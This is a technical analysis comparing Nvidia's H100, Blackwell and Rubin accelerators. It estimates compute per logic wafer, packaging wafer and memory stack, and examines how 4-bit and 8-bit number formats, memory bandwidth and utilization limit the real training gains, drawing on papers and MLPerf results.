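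A CoWoS wafer has room for the interposers of 29 H100s, 16 B200s or 12 Rubins, assuming they are square and laid out in a grid with the outer 3 mm of the wafer unused. These are direct counts, because the dies-per-wafer formula is too rough for pieces this large. Real interposers aren't exactly square, so the true numbers may differ slightly.

Before yield loss, the chips on a CoWoS wafer therefore provide 29 PFLOP/s in BF16 if they are H100s, 40 if they are B200s and 48 if they are Rubins. In FP8, the figures are 57, 80 and 210. Rubin provides 1.2 times as much compute per CoWoS wafer as Blackwell in BF16 and 2.6 times as much in FP8. Both gains are a quarter smaller than the gains per logic wafer.

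If a logic wafer provides dies for 18 B200s and a CoWoS wafer holds 16, Nvidia needs about 1.1 CoWoS wafers per logic wafer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, and its other figures imply about 280,000 logic wafers. That ratio of 1.3 roughly supports the per-wafer counts, though Nvidia was also still making some older chips. With the same die yield, Rubin would need 1.5 CoWoS wafers per logic wafer.

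Rubin's package area is the least reliable number here because it comes from a news report written before production began. In late 2025, Tom's Hardware looked at a Rubin board and found that the metal heat spreader, which hid the actual dimensions, was about the same size as Blackwell's. If the interposer is no larger than Blackwell's, the gains per CoWoS wafer are again 1.6-fold and 3.5-fold.

TSMC is also making larger interposers. In 2024, AnandTech's *TSMC Readies 8x Reticle Super Carrier Interposer For Next-Gen Chips* described a plan for a 5.5-reticle version with room for 12 memory stacks. Li (2026), in *Chips*, reports that TSMC has since mass-produced packages of that size. Larger interposers let designers build larger accelerators, but they don't add packaging capacity. Only nine square interposers of 5.5 reticles fit on a wafer, and their total area is slightly smaller than that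 of 16 Blackwell interposers.

### Compute per memory stack

The H100 has five working HBM stacks, and the three later accelerators have eight each. A stack in 2026 also contains more memory chips than one in 2023.

| | H100 | B200 (in GB200) | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity per stack (GB) | 16 | 23 | 36 | 36 |
| BF16 per stack (PFLOP/s) | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| FP8 per stack (PFLOP/s) | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 2.2 |
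| BF16 per GB (trillion FLOP/s) | 12 | 13 | 9 | 14 |
| FP8 per GB (trillion FLOP/s) | 25 | 27 | 17 | 61 |

Rubin provides more compute per memory stack than both Blackwell models, by the same factors of 1.6 and 3.5. The gain per gigabyte depends on which Blackwell model is the baseline. Rubin has the same memory capacity as the B300, so its gain per gigabyte equals its gain per stack. It has 1.5 times the capacity of the B200 used in the GB200, so its BF16 compute per gigabyte is only 3 percent higher.

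Memory makers can shift production between HBM and ordinary memory chips, so the scarce input may be the wafers used for both. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and that the ratio could approach four with HBM4, the type used in Rubin. A gigabyte for Rubin would then need up to a third more wafer area than a gigabyte for Blackwell. Rubin would have about 20 percent less BF16 compute per memory wafer than the B200, but 1.7 times as much FP8 compute.

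High speed requirements could further reduce the supply of usable stacks. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia wants HBM4 to send about 11 gigabits a second through each connection, a speed that memory makers find difficult to reach with acceptable yields.

### CPUs, switches and I/O dies

The compute-per-wafer figures so far cover only the accelerators' main dies. A Rubin rack also has 36 Vera CPUs and 36 switch chips, which carry data between its 72 accelerators. According to Chu and colleagues, Vera's main die uses the 3 nm process and is also about as large as the reticle limit allows. Every four accelerator dies therefore need one CPU die of similar size, which reduces BF16 compute per 3 nm wafer from 120 to 96 PFLOP/s. The switch chips also use 3 nm, and if they are equally large, the figure drops to 80 PFLOP/s.

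Rubin also has smaller dies for input and output (I/O), one for the connection to the CPU and one for the links to other accelerators. Nvidia moved these functions off the main dies, which left more room for arithmetic. Part of Rubin's gain per main die may therefore come from silicon the calculation leaves out. If the I/O dies are made on a 3 nm process, counting them lowers compute per wafer by 5 or 6 percent for every 100 mm² they add to a package.

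Supporting chips such as CPUs and switches seem to account for a larger share of the silicon in Rubin racks than in Blackwell racks. The Vera CPU has 227 billion transistors, 2.2 times as many as its predecessor, Grace. CPUs rise from about 20 to 25 percent of the combined CPU and accelerator transistors in a rack. The number of switch chips per rack doubles, as does the number of network adapters per accelerator. For a whole rack, Rubin's gain in BF16 compute per wafer is therefore probably somewhat smaller than 1.6-fold.

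Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* excludes host CPUs, switches and network adapters, so its estimate of the chip designers' share of advanced logic understates how many wafers AI uses. Chiam and colleagues include these parts and expect AI to take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027.

Their article also implies a much lower estimate of 6 Rubins per wafer, since they calculate that moving 25 percent of the 437,000 smartphone wafers on 3 nm to AI would allow about 0.7 million more Rubins. Counting a reticle-sized CPU and a reticle-sized switch chip for every two accelerators reduces the starting figure from 30 to 20. A die yield of 60 percent and a packaging yield of 90 percent then leave about 11. Lower yields or more supporting silicon would have to explain the remaining difference between 11 and 6. Estimates of the absolute number of accelerators per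 wafer could therefore be wrong by a factor of two. The ratios between generations are more reliable, because many of the same errors affect each generation's estimate.

### How much Rubin adds

How much Rubin adds to the supply of training compute depends on which input is scarce. For each input, the table shows the compute gained from one unit used to make Rubins, divided by the compute gained from one unit used to make Blackwells. The ratios assume equal yields and leave out supporting silicon.

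| Scarce input | BF16, over B200 | FP8, over B200 | BF16, over B300 | FP8, over B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 1.6× | 3.5× | 1.6× | 3.5× |
| CoWoS wafers | 1.2× | 2.6× | 1.2× | 2.6× |
| HBM stacks | 1.6× | 3.5× | 1.6× | 3.5× |
| HBM gigabytes | 1.0× | 2.3× | 1.6× | 3.5× |
| Memory wafers | 0.8× | 1.7× | 1.2× | 2.6× |

Packaging was the scarce input in 2023. Patel and colleagues reported that TSMC was using less than 70 percent of its 5 nm capacity, and that Nvidia had ordered H100 wafers early and was storing them until the packaging lines could take them. More compute per logic wafer would not have increased supply then. Epoch AI estimates that by the last quarter of 2025, the four largest chip designers were using 97 percent of the world's HBM. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues named 3 nm wafers as the main limit, with memory a close second, and reported that the packaging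 shortage was easing. They added that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around its 3 nm output.

Rubin's dies come from 3 nm production lines and Blackwell's from 5 nm lines, so a shortage of 3 nm wafers doesn't force Nvidia to choose between them. Chiam and colleagues expect Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026. If there is enough packaging and memory for both accelerators, every Rubin that replaces phone chips on a 3 nm wafer adds its full speed to the total supply of compute.

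When packaging or memory is scarce, Blackwell and Rubin compete for it. For a developer who trains in BF16, moving a CoWoS wafer from Blackwell to Rubin increases the peak compute obtained from that wafer by only about 20 percent, and moving a memory wafer from the B200 to Rubin could reduce it. In FP8, Rubin provides at least 1.7 times as much peak compute per wafer of either kind.

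## Lower-precision number formats and whether training can use them

More than half of Rubin's gain over Blackwell is available only in FP8 and formats with fewer bits. How much of that gain benefits training depends on how well a model learns with less precise arithmetic and how much of a training run can use it.

### How a chip stores and multiplies numbers

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The exponent gives a power of two and the mantissa gives the digits, so 6.5 is +1.625 × 2². More exponent bits widen the range between the smallest and largest numbers, while more mantissa bits divide that range more finely. BF16 has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits, which give it 128 values between 4 and 8. The usual 8-bit format, E4M3, is named after its four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. It has eight values between 4 and 8, including 6.5.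 The 4-bit format E2M1 has only two values in that interval, 4 and 6, so 6.5 is rounded to 6.

A circuit multiplies two such numbers by adding their exponents and multiplying their mantissas. The simplest design multiplies every bit of one mantissa by every bit of the other and adds up the results. Each mantissa has a leading bit that the format doesn't store because it is nearly always 1. With that bit included, the circuit needs 64 one-bit products for BF16 (8 × 8), 16 for E4M3 and 4 for E2M1. Computing fewer products takes fewer transistors and less energy.

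The rest of the chip shrinks less, because the tensor cores still add up the products in higher precision and the wiring that carries the numbers shrinks only in proportion to the number of bits. This helps explain why halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed rather than quadrupling it.

### From FP8 to NVFP4

Ignoring sign, E2M1 can represent only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The numbers in a neural network vary far more than that, so each group of them shares a scale factor. To quantize a group (convert it to the shorter format), the chip divides each number by the scale factor, which brings the largest close to 6, and rounds each result to the nearest available value.

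FP8 training uses scales too, but E4M3 can represent values up to 448, so larger groups of numbers can share a scale. In the FP8 run that Nvidia used for comparison in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), each 128 by 128 block of weights shares one scale. The MX ("microscaling") formats, an industry standard, use one power-of-two scale for every 32 numbers. NVFP4 uses one scale for every 16 numbers and stores it in E4M3, which allows values between the powers of two. But E4M3 covers a much narrower range than the MX scales, so NVFP4 adds a second, 32-bit scale for the whole tensor (an array such as all the weights in one layer).

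| Format | Exponent and mantissa bits | Numbers per scale | Storage per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 and 7 | No scale | 16 bits |
| MXFP8 | 4 and 3, or 5 and 2 | 32 | 8.25 bits |
| MXFP4 | 2 and 1 | 32 | 4.25 bits |
| NVFP4 | 2 and 1 | 16 | 4.5 bits |

Quantizing to NVFP4 takes three steps:

1. Tensor scale = 6 × 448 ÷ the largest magnitude in the tensor.
2. Block scale = the largest magnitude in the block ÷ 6. The chip multiplies this by the tensor scale and rounds it to E4M3 for storage.
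3. Each number ÷ the block scale, rounded to the nearest E2M1 value.

Suppose the largest magnitude in a tensor is 42 and one of the tensor's blocks contains the six numbers below, plus ten smaller ones. The tensor scale is 2,688 ÷ 42 = 64. The largest number in the block is 3.3, so the ideal block scale is 0.55. Multiplying this by 64 gives 35.2, which E4M3 rounds to 36, so the actual block scale is 36 ÷ 64 = 0.5625.

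| Original | Divided by 0.5625 | 4-bit value | NVFP4 result | MXFP4 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.31 | −0.55 | −0.5 | −0.28 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 2.31 | 2 | 1.13 | 1.5 |
| −2.2 | −3.91 | −4 | −2.25 | −2 |
| 3.3 | 5.87 | 6 | 3.38 | 3 |

MXFP4 has to round the ideal scale of 0.55 up to 1, the next power of two. No number in the block is then large enough to use the values 4 and 6. The average error is 0.18, compared with 0.08 for NVFP4. This example is close to the worst case for MXFP4. If the largest number had been just under 6, the two formats would have performed about equally well.

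### What keeps 4-bit training stable

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Most of the arithmetic is in linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights. Training each linear layer takes three matrix multiplications. One computes the layer's output, and the other two compute the gradients used to update the weights and carry the error back to earlier layers. Nvidia's method runs all three in NVFP4 but keeps a master copy of the weights in 32 bits so that tiny updates can accumulate.

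When Nvidia quantized every linear layer without other precautions, training diverged early, meaning the loss stopped falling and shot up. Several techniques together prevent this.

Stochastic rounding removes a systematic error. In the example above, 0.07 becomes 0 every time, so if it were a gradient, the weight that depends on it would never change. Stochastic rounding instead rounds it up to the next value about 25 percent of the time, which makes the result correct on average. It also adds random error to each number, so Nvidia uses it only for gradients. In a test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, applying it to weights or activations made training diverge.

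A Hadamard transform reduces outliers. One very large number forces a large scale on its whole block, and the small numbers in the block round to zero. The transform mixes the numbers by adding and subtracting them, so that (8, 0, 0, 0) becomes (4, 4, 4, 4). Transforming both matrices in a multiplication leaves their product unchanged, because HHᵀ is the identity matrix: (AH)(HᵀB) = AB. Nvidia uses the transform only in the multiplication that produces the weight gradients, mixing 16 numbers at a time with random sign flips.

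Weights present another difficulty because the backward pass reads the weight matrix in the other direction. If one pass used blocks of 16 along rows and the other used blocks along columns, the rounded weights would differ, and the gradients would be computed for a slightly different model. Nvidia avoids this by using a single scale for each 16 by 16 square of weights.

Some layers stay in higher precision. Nvidia found that the last few layers are the most sensitive to low precision, so in its 12-billion-parameter model it kept 16 percent of the linear layers in BF16, most of them near the end of the network. The attention calculation and the embeddings (which turn tokens into numbers) also stayed in BF16 or 32-bit precision.

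*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) estimates how much each technique contributes. With all of them and an additional correction, the final loss was 0.59 percent above BF16. The gap was 0.66 percent without stochastic rounding, 0.73 percent without the Hadamard transform, and 0.75 percent without square weight blocks. Quantizing the last four layers along with the others raised the gap to 0.91 percent. Nvidia's method, which lacks the additional correction, ended 0.94 percent above BF16.

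### Evidence from training runs

Early 4-bit experiments were short. *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* (2025) reports that models of up to 13 billion parameters came close to BF16 results after 100 billion tokens. Later work suggests that such tests are too short to show whether 4-bit training works. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, compared several methods on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters for up to a trillion tokens. The ranking of the methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often led at first. When they quantized every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, training looked healthy until it diverged after 300 billion tokens.

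Nvidia's 2025 paper reported the first public test over a much longer run, in which the same 12-billion-parameter model was trained twice on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The NVFP4 loss stayed within 1 percent of the FP8 loss for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5 percent above it. Benchmark scores differed little. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58 percent and the FP8 model 62.62 percent. The NVFP4 model was slightly better at mathematics and about 3 points worse at coding, though Nvidia suspects the coding gap is noise.

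Nvidia then used the format for models it released. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia trained a model with 120 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4. The model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 12 billion of them for each token. In NVFP4, some gradients that BF16 would have stored as tiny numbers became exactly zero, which affected 7 percent of the parameters by the end of training. Nvidia tried switching to MXFP8 late in training, but this improved only the loss and not the benchmark scores, so it stayed with NVFP4.

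Nobody has yet published a 4-bit training run at the scale of the leading models. The largest published run that Nvidia knows of, reported in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), trained a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, it used about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of what Llama 3.1 405B used in 2024.

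A second full run in BF16 would have been very expensive, so Nvidia branched off short BF16 runs at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and compared the losses. The gap averaged less than 0.4 percent. This is weaker evidence than two complete runs, because the BF16 branches started from weights that 4-bit training had produced. Training also diverged late in the run. Switching to BF16 at 16 trillion tokens did not prevent this, so continued 4-bit arithmetic was probably not the cause, although the test can't rule out damage from the earlier 4-bit training.

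Agrusa and colleagues report larger gaps against complete BF16 runs, at best just under 1.2 percent for their 8-billion-parameter model and just under 0.81 percent for their 30-billion-parameter one. These gaps are 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with Nvidia's 2025 method. Of the four changes they made to that method on the larger model, the most helpful was to how the backward pass handles gradients and other numbers. It included replacing stochastic rounding with a technique from *Quartet II* that is also correct on average but adds less random error.

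### What a 4-bit operation is worth

A natural way to value a low-precision operation is by how many more operations a model needs to reach the same loss. If 4-bit training needs 25 percent more operations than BF16 training, each 4-bit operation is worth 0.8 of a BF16 operation.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that lower precision acts like a smaller model. *QuEST* (2025) expresses the same idea by adding a factor to a standard formula for the loss:

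loss = A × (N × eff)^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. The factor eff depends on the precision. If eff is 0.8, a 10-billion-parameter model learns only as well as an 8-billion-parameter model would in full precision. *Quartet* (2025), as Agrusa and colleagues summarize it, treats rounding errors in the forward pass as equivalent to having fewer parameters, and biased gradients in the backward pass as equivalent to having less data.

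These laws are still unreliable at low precision. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports significant deviations from the earlier law, and predicts that beyond some number of tokens, more data makes a low-precision model worse. Nemotron 3 Ultra showed no sign of a growing penalty. Its initial gap to BF16 was 0.27 percent at 5 trillion tokens, 0.28 percent at 10 trillion and 0.25 percent at 16 trillion.

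Few studies have directly measured how much extra training lower precision requires. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues at AMD, 2026) compares the number of steps needed to train a 20-billion-parameter model to a fixed loss. MXFP4 needed 5 percent more steps than BF16, or 20 percent more without a technique that stops weights from flickering between two neighboring 4-bit values. That would make a 4-bit operation worth 0.95 or 0.83 of a BF16 one. But the model was trained on only about 2 billion tokens, and the team checked the loss every 768 steps, so the 5 percent difference, which is one interval between checks, is the smallest they could have detected.

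In Nvidia's 2025 paper, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens ended with a loss about 2.5 percent above BF16 in MXFP4 and about 1.5 percent above it in NVFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36 percent more tokens to reach the same loss as the NVFP4 model, so one percentage point of loss was equivalent to about 36 percent more training. Applying this ratio to other runs gives another rough estimate of the value of their operations.

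| NVFP4 run | Loss gap | Extra tokens implied | Value of one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, against BF16 branches | 0.4% | 13% | 0.88 |
| 30 billion parameters, best method | 0.81% | 28% | 0.78 |
| 8 billion parameters, best method | 1.2% | 45% | 0.69 |
| 12 billion parameters, against FP8 | 1.5% | 59% | 0.63 |

The exchange rate varies with the size of the model and the length of the run, so these values could be well off. They also overstate the compute lost to the gap, because developers can close it with less. In the 12-billion-parameter model, switching only the forward pass to BF16 for the last 18 percent of training, about 6 percent of the run's computation, cut the gap from 1.5 to 0.5 percent.

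So a 4-bit operation should count for perhaps 0.6 to 0.95 as much as a 16-bit one. AI 2027's forecast weights operations by their length in bits, which would count it as a quarter. That weighting is reasonable for comparing chips, but it greatly underestimates how much a 4-bit operation contributes to training.

### How much faster a whole run becomes

The more serious mistake is to apply the 4-bit peak speed to the whole run. Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up when only part of the work gets faster:

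speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

p is the share of the original running time that benefits, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. The table assumes the original run is entirely in BF16 and sets s to each chip's ratio of peak speeds.

| Share of time that benefits | GB200, FP8 (s = 2) | GB200, NVFP4 (s = 4) | Rubin, FP8 (s = 4.4) | Rubin, NVFP4 (s = 8.75) | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
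| 60% | 1.4× | 1.8× | 1.9× | 2.1× | 2.5× |
| 80% | 1.7× | 2.5× | 2.6× | 3.4× | 5× |
| 90% | 1.8× | 3.1× | 3.3× | 4.9× | 10× |

Moving from FP8 to NVFP4 on Rubin doubles the peak speed, but if 80 percent of a training run's time benefits, the run is only 1.3 times as fast.

The share depends on the model and the training method. In *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), the linear layers that run in 4 bits hold about 77 percent of the parameters of Llama3-8B and 80 percent of those of a smaller model, though the share of parameters is only a rough guide to the share of time. If linear layers took up all of the running time and 16 percent of that time stayed in BF16, as in Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model, the speed-up would be at most 2.7-fold on the GB200 and 3.9-fold on Rubin. Using FP8 instead of BF16 for the sensitive layers, which Nvidia's paper also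 allows, would raise Rubin's limit to 7.5-fold and so gives Rubin's owners a strong reason to choose FP8.

Measured gains are smaller still. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter Llama-type model on Blackwell-generation hardware. Each accelerator processed 18,800 tokens a second in BF16 and 27,600 in NVFP4 with Nvidia's standard software. That is a 1.5-fold gain, although NVFP4's peak speed is at least four times that of BF16. By Amdahl's law, a gain of this size would be expected if only about 40 percent of the BF16 training time benefited from the higher peak speed. Part of the reason is that 4-bit training adds work, since the chip has to calculate scaling factors, pack the numbers and arrange them separately for the forward and backward passes, often sending data to memory and back between these steps.

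Hu wrote software that combines these steps and reached 37,900 tokens a second, twice the BF16 speed. Better software can therefore recover some of the missing gain, but Hu's fast methods reduced accuracy. One that ran at 37,200 tokens a second ended with a loss 2.1 percent above BF16's. Nvidia's software with the last four blocks in BF16 ended 0.87 percent above, at 27,100 tokens a second. By the exchange rate above, closing that gap would take about 31 percent more training, leaving a net gain of only about 10 percent over BF16. The estimate is crude, and Hu ran each method only once. Large models may do better, since Nemotron 3 Ultra's gap was smaller, but Nvidia has not reported how much time the format saved on that model.

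### How quickly new formats spread

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) tracks the formats used to train notable models. FP16 (an older 16-bit format) and BF16 each gained some users in the first two years, reached half of new models around the third year and became the default within five. Based on that pattern, Epoch AI expected FP8 to become the standard by about 2028, with 4-bit training possibly following later. It could identify the format for only 272 of 837 models, and many leading developers no longer disclose theirs. Early adopters tend to be among the developers using the most compute, so adoption at the frontier could be faster than these figures suggest.

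FP8 seems to be roughly on this schedule. The H100 brought it to customers in late 2022, so half of new models should have been using it by about the end of 2025. In September 2025, Nvidia described FP8 training as "widely adopted" but gave no count. Wang and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, as evidence that 8-bit training works at the frontier. However, Nvidia itself trained Nemotron 3 Nano, a smaller model it released in 2025, on 25 trillion tokens in BF16, which suggests that FP8 had not become the default three years after the H100.

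Adoption of 4-bit training can be dated from Blackwell, which became the dominant accelerator in 2025. The Nemotron models fit the early phase, when a few developers try a new format. If the pattern of earlier formats holds, NVFP4 or something like it would reach half of new models around 2028 and become the default around 2030. Nvidia went straight from BF16 for Nemotron 3 Nano to NVFP4 for Nemotron 3 Super, so other developers may skip FP8 as well. Developers who stay with BF16 also give up more performance on Rubin than on any earlier chip. But the main evidence at scale comes from Nvidia, which sells the hardware, and the method requires more than a change of format. A forecast for 2030 should therefore assume a mixture of formats, with FP8 as the safer assumption for most training.

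### Why the gain can't be repeated many times

Number formats went from 16 bits to 4 in two halvings, and only two more are possible before they reach a single bit. Each further halving is likely to bring a smaller gain than the one before.

Models lose more accuracy as numbers get shorter. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) models the effective number of parameters as a curve that flattens as bits are added, so removing bits reduces that number only slightly at first and more later. In *QuEST*, 4-bit models offered a slightly better trade-off between size and accuracy than 3-bit models, and a better one than models at any higher precision. That puts the best precision near 4 bits, although better training methods could lower it. *QuEST* also trained models with 1-bit weights and activations without divergence, so shorter formats are possible but less attractive.

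The hardware savings also shrink. An NVFP4 number takes 4.5 bits, including its share of the block scale. A 2-bit format with the same scales would take 2.5 bits, so it would reduce the data by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2. The circuits that add up the products in higher precision would stay the same size.

Even if a 2-bit format doubled the peak speed and lost no accuracy, the parts of training that stay in higher precision would limit its benefit. If lower precision speeds up work that took 80 percent of a run's original time, doubling Rubin's 4-bit speed would raise the overall speed-up from 3.4-fold to 4.1-fold, a gain of about 19 percent.

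## Memory bandwidth and the share of peak speed that training achieves

A chip reaches its peak speed only if numbers arrive from memory as fast as its circuits can multiply them. From the B200 to Rubin, Nvidia raised peak speed 3.5-fold in FP8 and NVFP4 but raised memory bandwidth, the rate at which HBM delivers data, only 2.4-fold. Some of the speed gain in these shorter formats may therefore go unused. Peak speed in BF16 grew less than bandwidth, so Rubin should get closer to its peak in that format than Blackwell does.

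### The roofline model

The roofline model estimates the highest speed a chip can reach on one step of a calculation:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" is the number of arithmetic operations the step performs for each byte it moves to or from HBM. If this number is below the chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, memory bandwidth limits the step's speed and the step is memory-bound. Above that ratio, the arithmetic circuits are the limit and the step is compute-bound.

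The H100 has 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives 576 TB/s for a GB300 rack, or 8 TB/s per accelerator, the same as the B200. Nvidia now lists 19.2 TB/s for Rubin, down from the 22 TB/s it quoted at the start of 2026.

| Break-even point (operations per byte) | H100 | B200 (in GB200) | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 300 | 310 | 310 | 210 |
| FP8 | 590 | 630 | 630 | 910 |
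| FP4 | none | 1,250 | 1,880 | 1,820 |

An FP8 number takes half as many bytes as a BF16 number, so the same calculation does about twice as many operations per byte. On the H100 and B200, the break-even point also doubles with each halving of the format, so peak speed is about as hard to reach in a shorter format. On Rubin, the break-even point more than quadruples from BF16 to FP8, so a step has to use each number about 2.2 times as often in FP8 as in BF16 to keep the chip at its peak.

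### Which training steps reach the break-even point

Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes a transformer, the design behind most language models, as a sequence of matrix multiplications with simpler steps in between, such as normalization, that treat each number separately. The two kinds of step use memory very differently.

Suppose a layer has 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, and processes 8,192 tokens at once. Each output number takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole matrix multiplication takes 2 × 8,192³, or 1.1 trillion operations. The chip has to read the inputs and weights and write the outputs, which are three matrices of 67 million numbers each, or about 400 MB in BF16. The multiplication therefore takes 2,700 operations per byte moved, 13 times Rubin's break-even point. Rubin needs 275 microseconds for the arithmetic and 21 microseconds to move the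 data, and it can do both at the same time.

In NVFP4, each number in the inputs and weights takes 4.5 bits. If the chip writes the outputs in BF16, it moves 210 MB, and the multiplication does 5,200 operations per byte moved. This is still above the break-even point of 1,820, but the margin has fallen from 13-fold to less than threefold. These figures assume that the chip moves each number only once. In practice, chips often reread parts of a large matrix because it doesn't fit in on-chip memory.

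A mixture-of-experts model divides the same tokens among many smaller layers. If there are 256 experts and each token goes to eight of them, each expert receives 256 of the 8,192 tokens on average. An expert with 8,192 inputs and 2,048 outputs still has to load all 17 million of its weights, but it uses each one for only 256 tokens.

| Step on Rubin | Operations per byte | Time for arithmetic (microseconds) | Time for data (microseconds) |
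|---|---|---|---|
| Large multiplication, BF16 | 2,700 | 275 | 21 |
| Large multiplication, NVFP4 | 5,200 | 31 | 11 |
| One expert, BF16 | 220 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| One expert, NVFP4 | 740 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Normalization | 1 | 2 | 14 |

The expert is just above Rubin's break-even point in BF16 but well below it in NVFP4, where it runs at 40 percent of the peak speed. It therefore runs only 3.5 times as fast in NVFP4 as in BF16, although the peak speed is 8.75 times as high.

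The normalization in the table applies to the large layer's 67 million numbers. At about four operations per number, it does roughly one four-thousandth of the arithmetic in the large multiplication. But the chip has to read and write every number. This takes 14 microseconds, nearly half as long as the multiplication takes in NVFP4, and faster tensor cores don't reduce that time.

Memory bandwidth also limits how fast the weights can be updated. The usual method, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, so with 32-bit storage each update moves about 30 bytes per weight but performs only about a dozen operations. For the large layer, an update takes about 105 microseconds on Rubin, more than three times as long as the NVFP4 multiplication. Developers reduce the share of time spent on updates by processing many tokens between them and dividing each update among accelerators.

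How much memory bandwidth limits attention depends on the software. A simple program writes every attention score to memory. With vectors of 128 numbers, a common size, each score takes 256 operations and fills two bytes in BF16, so the step does at most 128 operations per byte, below every break-even point in the table above. Developers therefore use fused programs, which combine several steps and keep the scores on the chip until they are no longer needed. Memory bandwidth then matters much less, but calculating the exponentials can become the slowest step. This is probably why Nvidia doubled the speed of that calculation in the B300.

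### Calculating utilization

The roofline sets a ceiling for each step. Utilization measures how much of the peak a whole training run achieves:

utilization = 6 × active parameters × tokens ÷ (accelerators × peak FLOP/s × seconds)

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes four. The formula doesn't count the operations that compute attention scores or those that the chips repeat to save memory.

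Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Based on the chips and running time given earlier, training ran at 39 percent of the BF16 peak.

Applied to Hu's measurements for an 8-billion-parameter model on Blackwell-generation hardware, the same formula gives 0.90 PFLOP/s of useful work per accelerator in BF16, or 36 percent of the B200's peak. Nvidia's standard NVFP4 software raised this to 1.3 PFLOP/s, only 13 percent of the 4-bit peak. Hu's fastest software reached 18 percent. If the chips were B300s, which have a higher 4-bit peak, the two NVFP4 percentages would be a third lower.

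So training became faster while utilization fell by half or more. At the H100's 40 percent utilization, a B200 training in 4-bit precision would reach 4 PFLOP/s, two to three times what Hu measured. Hu's model was small, and a larger one would probably achieve higher utilization because its matrix multiplications are larger.

### Benchmark results for Blackwell and Rubin

The industry group MLCommons runs MLPerf Training, a benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. Companies submit their own results. The benchmark reports time rather than utilization, so it is mainly useful here for comparing accelerators on the same task. Its largest test uses DeepSeek-V3, which according to MLCommons (2026) has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token.

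Rubin first appeared in MLPerf Training in the November 2026 round, version 6.1. The table combines results from Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, CoreWeave and Google. Google doesn't name the model it ran on 256 GB300s, but it was almost certainly DeepSeek-V3, because Google's TPU time for the same kind of test matches the one Hardwareluxx lists for that model. The GB200 time is calculated from CoreWeave's statement that its Rubins were 2.7 times as fast.

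| DeepSeek-V3, November 2026 | Accelerators | Minutes | Accelerators × minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 256 | About 48 | 12,200 |
| GB300 | 256 | 31.96 | 8,200 |
| GB300 | 8,192 | 1.53 | 12,500 |
| GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 14,100 |
| Rubin (CoreWeave) | 256 | 17.65 | 4,500 |
| Rubin | 256 | 16.12 | 4,100 |
| Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 4,200 |
| Google TPU7x | 8,192 | 1.70 | 13,900 |

CoreWeave's 2.7-fold gain from GB200 to Rubin is the most direct comparison, because the same company ran both systems with the same number of accelerators. The gain exceeds the increases in both BF16 speed (1.6-fold) and bandwidth (2.4-fold), which suggests that part of the training ran in lower-precision formats. Peak FP8 and NVFP4 speeds rose 3.5-fold, so if both systems used those formats, Rubin's utilization was 77 percent of the GB200's. Both generations have two dies per package, so training per logic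 wafer also rose about 2.7-fold on this test.

CoreWeave measured a smaller gain on Llama 3.1 8B, where 72 Rubins were 1.9 times as fast as 72 GB200s, finishing in 7.16 minutes instead of 13.70. Rubin improves on the GB200 by more than that in both low-precision arithmetic and memory bandwidth, so if the training used FP8 or NVFP4, something else must have limited the speedup. Possible causes are new, poorly tuned software and the links between chips.

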